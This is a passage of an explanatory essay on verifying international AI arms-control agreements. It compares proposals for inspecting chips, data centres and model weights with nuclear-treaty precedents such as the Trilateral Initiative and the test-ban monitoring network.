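AI could make the loop worse, because an inspector's software might extract more information from harmless-looking records than the host expected. For example, a series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better tools.

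Daley proposes that the host should be able to check what each monitoring channel collects, keeps and passes on. An information barrier is meant to separate what is collected from what is passed on, but he considers it unproven for large computing sites facing a hostile state. The loop is a danger wherever the evidence depends on the secret, so it applies less to the memory-filling test, whose answers contain nothing about the weights. But the inspector still needs the kind of access that restarts the loop to know that a server has no hidden drive.

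Governments must also decide how much proof is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate how often an earthquake might be mistaken for an explosion, but they could not say how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

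Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email, with no change in inventory for anyone to inspect. They argue that neither computing time nor model weights can be inspected or limited, that China would sign an agreement and cheat, and that the United States should instead deny its rivals chips and the tools to make them. They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing the "category error" argument, and that they edited that section.

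The point about inventory is a good objection to rules on how people use a model, but it matters less for custody or deletion, where the inspector checks only whether a file is there. The claim that weights can't be inspected is also too broad. A hash can identify a declared file very reliably, although nobody can verify a limit on the number of copies.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of denying chips to a rival has a similar difficulty, because it requires knowing where the chips go. They give examples of how poorly governments track this at present. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. This evidence weakens the case for export controls as well as any easy optimism about tracking chips under a treaty.

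The historical record doesn't settle the dispute either. Dodge and Hochberg point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but other governments knew about those violations and failed to punish them, so the failure was in enforcement rather than detection. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties, but few states are known to have tried to cheat them, so they have had few serious tests.

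Others want to adapt particular methods. Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for an equivalent of each in AI. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping information about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rates in the middle. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest to Baker's proposal, rates low because no central body has the power to demand one. This obstacle is mainly institutional, so better instruments would not remove it.

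*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. The paper proposes a new organisation for AI that would monitor data on power use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a state that has a powerful ally.

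The work came out of a two-day event in April 2026, so it is more a sketch than a tested design. The team also sees problems that the nuclear precedent doesn't solve. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision. The proposed monitoring could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not a copied weight file on a drive.

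### A method that arrived too late

The Trilateral Initiative shows that a workable method isn't enough. Russia demonstrated the measuring system in 2009, seven years after the governments involved had lost interest in using it. Shea still thinks the work proved that acceptable arrangements are possible when the parties want to cooperate. But he wrote in 2020 that no party had accepted any method of measuring secret warhead material, even for hypothetical use. Daley makes the same point about AI, that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

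Governments need not wait for political will before doing the technical work. Daley describes how an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, but its sensor network has operated and detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Unlike the Trilateral Initiative, the treaty had an organisation and a budget that outlasted the political setback. Baker adds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, sometimes quickly after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's programme.

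Delaying inspections harms verification more for model weights than for plutonium. Inspectors can still measure the plutonium that the IAEA was unable to inspect in 2002 if the two governments change their minds. But no later inspection can establish how many copies of a model were made before inspections began. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling the use of an existing one would require more invasive measures. Daley similarly says that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model.

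The official plans that feature in the 2026 debate do not reach this level of detail. Dodge and Hochberg describe the American plan of July 2025 as a programme for winning a technological race, and the Chinese plan of the same month as a call for international cooperation, shared technology and a new World AI Cooperation Organization. In their account, neither plan includes a way to verify where weights are or whether a host has deleted them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should protect unreleased weights from theft, but the code gives a rival state no right to check.

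Daley writes about a treaty that doesn't yet exist, as do Andersson Sundén and colleagues. No government backs the draft by Scher and colleagues, which relies mainly on training limits, chip tracking and research restrictions, and would let people keep using current models. Governments may have unpublished proposals that go further, but the public debate so far covers counting chips in much more detail than confirming that a model is gone.
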